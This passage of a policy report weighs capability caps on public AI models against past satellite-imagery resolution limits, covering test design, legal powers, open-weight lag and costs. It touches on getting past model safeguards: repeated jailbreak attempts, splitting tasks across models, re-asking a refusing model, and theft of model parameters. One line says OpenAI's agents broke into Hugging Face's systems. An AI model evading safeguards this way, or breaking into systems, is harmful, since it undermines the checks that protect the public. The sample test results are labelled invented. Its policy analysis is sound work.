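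Planet was in a similar position when it withheld its pictures of the Middle East. In both cases officials made a request they might not have had the legal power to enforce, and a company with a lot to lose agreed. Kessler was fairly open about the pressure, telling Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary process.

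The government has so far had less influence as a customer over AI companies than it had over satellite companies. Anthropic wanted extra guardrails on military use of its models. When contract talks broke down, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, but Anthropic did not give way. It depends much less on federal money than GeoEye did, which also explains why an exclusive purchase would be difficult.

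### What a cap would have to measure

Ground sample distance (GSD) is a single physical number, which an inspector can check by buying a picture. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. De Mooy notes that an earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and that the EU uses 10²⁵. Companies can know this number before training starts, which makes it convenient for a regulator.

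But training computation is more like the size of a telescope's mirror than the sharpness of its pictures. It indicates roughly what a model might be able to do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and further training can add abilities without pushing the total over the threshold. De Mooy therefore calls the figure a screen and not a definition of risk. It also can't distinguish Fable from Mythos, because they share an underlying model and so have the same figure.

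Capping what the public version of a model can do requires measuring its ability directly, and there is no single ability to measure. A model may be good at finding flaws in software and bad at exploiting them, or good at both but unable to move through a company's network without being noticed. Scores also depend on how a model is tested. It will usually do better if it can run code, search the web and retry after a failure than if it has to answer once from memory.

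The limit itself can also fail. A resampled picture no longer contains the missing detail, but Fable's full ability is still there behind the classifiers, and each request is another chance to reach it. If one attempt has probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, and attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At *p* = 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can close a suspicious account long before the hundredth. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It says that what gets past the new classifier is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But it suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and it expects someone to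 eventually find a universal jailbreak.

If someone finds a jailbreak, an AI company can retrain its classifier to block the same technique for every user, whereas a satellite company can't get back a sharp picture that a customer has bought. This repair works only for a model on the company's own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can neither repair the safeguards nor stop users from removing them.

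Customers can also combine models. An attacker might divide a task into steps that each look harmless, or use Fable for the planning and an open-weight model for the part that Fable refuses. De Mooy warns that rules for single models do not cover this kind of system. Similarly, the satellite rule does not cover customers' own software.

### A cyber cap written as a test

A regulator could still write a usable condition if it fixed everything that affects the score. Suppose it wants a public model to give attackers little help beyond what they can already download. It might write:

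> The public version may score no more than ten percentage points above the best open-weight model, at 95% confidence, on the agency's 300 sealed tasks, with the agency's tools and up to ten attempts per task.

Each task is a program with a hidden flaw. The model has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. It passes if the code works, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. The tasks are sealed because a model that had seen them in training could pass from memory. Skilled testers try to get around the public version's safeguards, since an attacker would.

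The following results are invented.

| Version | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 60 of 300 | 20% |
| Public version, against skilled testers | 72 of 300 | 24% |
| Version for approved users | 210 of 300 | 70% |

The approved version is 50 points better than what anyone can download, and the public version only 4 points better. The cap therefore withholds most of the advantage:

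share withheld = (70 − 24) ÷ (70 − 20) = 92%

A sample of 300 tasks leaves some uncertainty. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the allowance at 95% confidence is:

1.645 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 300) = 5.6 points

The public version's true lead could plausibly be as large as 4 + 5.6 = 9.6 points, so it just passes. With only 100 tasks and the same percentages, the allowance would be 9.6 points and the possible lead 13.6 points, so the model would fail. If the testers had 100 attempts per task and solved 93 of the 300, the measured lead alone would be 11 points, and the model would also fail. Because the model is the same in all three cases, people who argue about the number of tasks or attempts are arguing about how strict the cap should be.

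A model that refused every request involving code would also pass, so the regulator could add a second condition, for example that the public version block no more than 20 of 1,000 ordinary programming requests. Resolution caps never needed such a condition, because resampling removed a known amount of detail from every picture.

The agency would also have to repeat the test whenever the company changes the model, its tools or its classifiers, and whenever a better open-weight model appears. If a new open-weight model solved 35% of the tasks, this public version would be weaker than a free download, and the company could reasonably ask for a looser limit. The Kyl-Bingaman limit was out of date for years because it wasn't properly checked, so a condition for AI should name the agency that repeats the test and set a date for doing so.

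A cap on help with biological attacks would need its own tests, which would be much harder to write because testers can't safely carry out an attack to see whether the instructions work.

### Who can order a limit or a suspension

The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may request that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it may fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power extends only to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model from the EU and keep selling it elsewhere.

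US federal law gives the government a power it can use quickly, but the legal basis for it is uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China.

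One problem is that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear whether a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now.

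The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the outputs. Access could then gradually transfer the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good reply, though distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

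Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little left to decide. The government would have a stronger legal case for shutter control, because satellite companies accept it as a condition of their licences, whereas Anthropic had accepted no such condition.

The constitutional objections to shutter control would also apply to AI. Ordering a company not to answer questions looks more like a restraint on speech than ordering it not to photograph a harbour. A licensing law would probably need to set clear standards, require a quick decision, provide access to a judge and make the government justify any refusal.

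State laws mostly require disclosure. According to Tam's *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A state might penalise a company that breaks these rules, but they do not let officials decide how capable a public model may be.

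The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor might well find that a public model exceeds its intended limit, but the company would decide how to respond because the accord is voluntary.

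Congress could create a proper power to cap public models, and the Democrats who take control of both chambers in January have promised more oversight. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one group of business leaders wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The satellite rules would be a useful template for the deadlines and appeals in such a law, but not for court review.

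## How long a cap on public AI models could hold

A legal power to cap public AI models is useful only while people can't get the same capability somewhere else. The replacement lag is the time from when a capped capability first appears in an American company's model to when the public can get an equivalent from a foreign developer or in an open-weight model. When American companies led in optical satellite images, foreign companies took four to seven years to match each new level of sharpness. Most current estimates of the lag for AI are between two and seven months.

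Those estimates generally measure the lag from the release of a closed model, one that runs only on computers its developer controls. The developer has the capability before release, so the true lag is longer by however long it keeps the model to itself. For example, The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new way of attacking the mathematics behind two encryption standards, a result it announced on 30 November 2026.

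### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a separate estimate for cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyberattacks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. All the models named in the table are Chinese except Amazon's.

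| Source and date | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The leading ones | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The leading ones since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
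| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and others to an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyber tasks, so its lag on the network attack was longer than the headline range.

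AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch's October estimate is back at 6 to 7 months, but it comes from different tests, and neither result establishes a trend.

Raschka counted back from the day each open-weight model became downloadable to the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Fable 5 had reached Amazon Ergo's lower score by 9 June, and if no open-weight model reached that score before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 148 days. How long a cap holds therefore depends heavily on when the next foreign model happens to come out.

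Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests. Doubling Epoch's four-month estimate would give eight months. But the paper also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. Four months is a reasonable working figure for the lag in general ability, and six for cyber skills, but either could be wrong by several months.

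### Four months against fourteen years

Regulators limited American images of Israel to a resolution of 2 m in July 1998, and a European company began selling sharper pictures of the whole country 14 years later, in 2012. That is 42 times as long as a four-month lag. But 14 years is the most generous estimate of how long the satellite controls worked, because Russia may have been selling 1.5 m pictures all along. American companies' lead of four to seven years in optical sharpness is a fairer measure, and it is 12 to 21 times as long as four months.

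The best score on Epoch's index has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag is worth:

15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5 points

Epoch AI actually measured an average gap of 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores rise in jumps, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was then about 6 points ahead, at 157.7. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro came out with a score of 159.4, widening the gap to nearly 8 points, although Kimi K2.6 was still only five months behind.

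A regulator could not safely enforce a limit defined by such small differences. Epoch's margin of error puts Kimi K2.6 between 148.4 and 159.3, a range more than twice as wide as the 5 points at stake. Some of that error probably affects every model in the same way, so comparisons between models are more precise than the range suggests, but a company whose model narrowly failed would still have good grounds to object.

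### A fixed cap and a moving one

Suppose the best American model scores 160 when the government introduces a cap. Suppose also that American and open-weight models both improve by 15 points a year, with open-weight models staying 5 points behind. A fixed cap would hold public American models at 160, while a moving cap would let them match the best open-weight model, much as the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment lets American companies match the resolution of foreign images of Israel.

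| Months after the cap begins | Best American model, for approved users | Best open-weight model | Public American model, fixed cap | Public American model, moving cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 155 | 160 | 155 |
| 4 | 165 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 12 | 175 | 170 | 160 | 170 |
| 24 | 190 | 185 | 160 | 185 |

After four months, the fixed cap withholds 5 points that the public can't get anywhere else. After a year it withholds 15 points, but anyone can get 10 of them by downloading a Chinese model. The protection is the same as at four months, while the cost to American companies rises every month. The cap would still stop some careless or lazy misuse, since not everyone will bother to set up a Chinese model, but a serious attacker would do so.

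The moving cap always withholds the 5 points that nobody else offers. But American companies can never sell the public a model better than one people can download for free, and if one foreign developer publishes a dangerous model, the limit automatically rises for everybody. NOAA had the same complaint about its old radar rules.

A moving cap also needs frequent checks. With a yearly review, as NOAA's rules required for images of Israel, open-weight models would be 15 points above the cap just before each update, three times the advantage the cap was meant to withhold. Monthly reviews would limit that excess to a little over 1 point.

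The government could avoid most of this measuring by making companies wait a set time, for example four months, between releasing a model to approved users and releasing it to the public. A fixed wait is easy to check but will often be the wrong length. For Fable 5.1's general abilities, a four-month wait would have continued for almost two months after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The time limits in the 2020 satellite rule would be much too long for AI. The standard maximum for a condition, before extensions, is one year, which is three times the four-month lag. The 60 days allowed for a licence decision would use up half of that lag.

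### What defenders can do in a few months

Even a four-month cap can give lasting protection against software attacks, because a flaw in a program stops being useful to an attacker once users have installed the fix.

According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the company used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla probably can't sustain that rate, because the first search finds the easiest bugs, but attackers with a similar model would also find those bugs first.

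Firefox is close to the ideal case, because one organisation controls the program and can send updates directly to users. A hospital may depend on dozens of suppliers and own machines that it can't switch off for an update. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew does. Hospitals' slowness weakens the case for a short delay but makes a longer one more valuable.

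Security fixes can help attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the model could infer each flaw from its fix. A head start therefore protects people only if they receive the updates before attackers get a model that can do this.

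A cap also helps only the defenders that the company or the government approves. Everyone else has to wait as long as the attackers do, or use an open-weight model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Delangue's argument is persuasive for a company with good engineers, but not for a hospital that has nobody to run the model.

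jyn, in *a year to fix security*, a pessimistic blog post about GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the Chinese model, nevertheless says that the early-access programmes did a lot of good before such capabilities became downloadable. That seems right for cyberattacks. For help with biological weapons, four months would buy much less, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown disease in that time.

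### Whether the average applies to the worst capabilities

The lag can also be much longer than average for the skills that a cap is meant to control. Open-weight models have caught up much faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, published these scores for GLM-5.3, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

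| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's scores for its own model on 14 August. If those scores are right, a Chinese model had matched Mythos at finding flaws just over two months after its release, but was still far behind at exploiting them. Z.ai has an interest in reporting good scores for its model, but it is unlikely to have invented the two unfavourable results.

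Government testers found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it on 41 flaws from Google's Chrome browser, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it could not complete the hardest stages of an attack. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

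A cap on writing exploits may therefore last longer than a cap on finding flaws, perhaps well over half a year. But an attacker does not need the best model. GLM-5.3 could still do great damage, though it completed only 53% as many attack tasks as Mythos 5, and a skilled person can supply the steps it gets wrong. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

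Cheap models also allow more attempts. AISI estimates that a full run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with Claude. Repetition helps only with steps that the model can sometimes complete.

Open-weight models catch up quickly on general ability, so their average lag is a fairly good reason to reject a broad cap. It is a poor reason to reject every cap, because a narrow one on the skills where these models remain furthest behind would protect more and restrict ordinary users less.

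### Who pays AI companies

GeoEye got more than half of its revenue from one US agency, but AI companies sell mostly to private customers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its first public share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together provided about 25%. If Anthropic counted the US government as one customer, the government's share was at most 10%, but agencies that bought separately or through cloud companies might not have been counted together.

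Dependence on private customers gives Washington less leverage when it asks for a favour. An imagery company that refuses a request risks its main source of income, while Anthropic has already refused the Pentagon's terms and kept growing. But the same dependence makes a company more afraid of losing permission to sell. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A threat to suspend its models is therefore much more serious than a threat to cancel a contract, and the order of June 2026 made it credible.

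Buying exclusivity, as the Pentagon did in Afghanistan, would be extremely expensive. Suppose a cap cost Anthropic 10% of its sales for four months, and the government paid compensation:

$16.8 billion ÷ 3 × 10% = $560 million a month

That is about 160 times the 2001 fee for Ikonos images, adjusted for inflation. Other companies with similar models would also want payment, and paying them all would not keep a Chinese model off the internet.

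Private revenue also strengthens lobbying against a broad cap. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and many of them would complain if their tools fell behind. Anthropic also needs its sales to keep growing because it has agreed to buy up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some agreements are conditional, but the full amount averages about $81 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

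AI companies can make the same argument about open-weight models that DigitalGlobe made about foreign satellites. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. If a cap made American models noticeably worse at these tasks, customers could switch within days, whereas a buyer who wanted a foreign alternative to Ikonos in 1999 had to wait years.

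Companies will accept some delay for safety. The Straits Times reported that in early December Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next top model by at least six weeks. But thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any wider slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic would probably resist a cap that applied only to it.

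A narrow cap, such as one only on helping users break into computers, would meet less resistance, since few businesses pay to use Claude for that. But because companies that lose little from a cap have little reason to challenge it, a narrow cap could stay in force after it no longer serves its purpose, as the limit on satellite images of Israel did, unless the law sets an end date.

### What could lengthen the lag

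Restricting the chips that foreign developers train on is the most direct way to lengthen the lag. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and that Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips. Many of them rented those chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the Commerce Department tightened its rules. The developer of the GLM models has delayed its releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

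Tom's Hardware also describes stronger defences against the distillation of American models. It suggests the two measures together could extend the lag, now three to six months, to as much as nine. A nine-month lag is worth about 11 points on Epoch's index, instead of 5. The nine-month figure is a trade journalist's estimate and could easily be wrong. For example, DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, although Nvidia's Rubin is rated at 25 times the speed of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model at low precision.

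Chip controls would not slow American developers of open-weight models. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind the closed models when it came out. Even if every Chinese developer fell a year behind, a cap on closed models would last only about six months unless it also covered the models Amazon and others publish. The White House's voluntary review does not cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web.

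All of this assumes that nobody steals the capped model. A thief who copied its parameters would immediately have the full capability without the safeguards, and could publish the parameters for everyone. An imaging company could lose a few sharp pictures to a thief and still control the satellite, but a single theft of a model's parameters could end the cap. A government that imposes a cap should therefore also require strong security for the parameters.

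Agreement between governments could do more than any of these measures. Nearly all the leading open-weight models now come from China, so a deal between two governments would cover most of the supply, whereas ten countries had launched sharp optical imaging satellites by 2017. The deal could begin by requiring developers to wait a short time before publishing a model's parameters, and outsiders could check compliance by watching when the parameters become available to download. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks is very little time to repair software, but Z.ai's decision shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes accept a delay.

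Chinese companies win users abroad by offering free downloads, so they would need a reason to wait longer. Washington might be reluctant too. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She suspects that no lead will ever feel large enough. Her argument applies less to a cap on public models than to a limit on training, because under a cap a company can keep improving the version it reserves for approved users. But the company pays for that research largely from sales to everyone else, so a broad cap that lasted for years would eventually slow it too.
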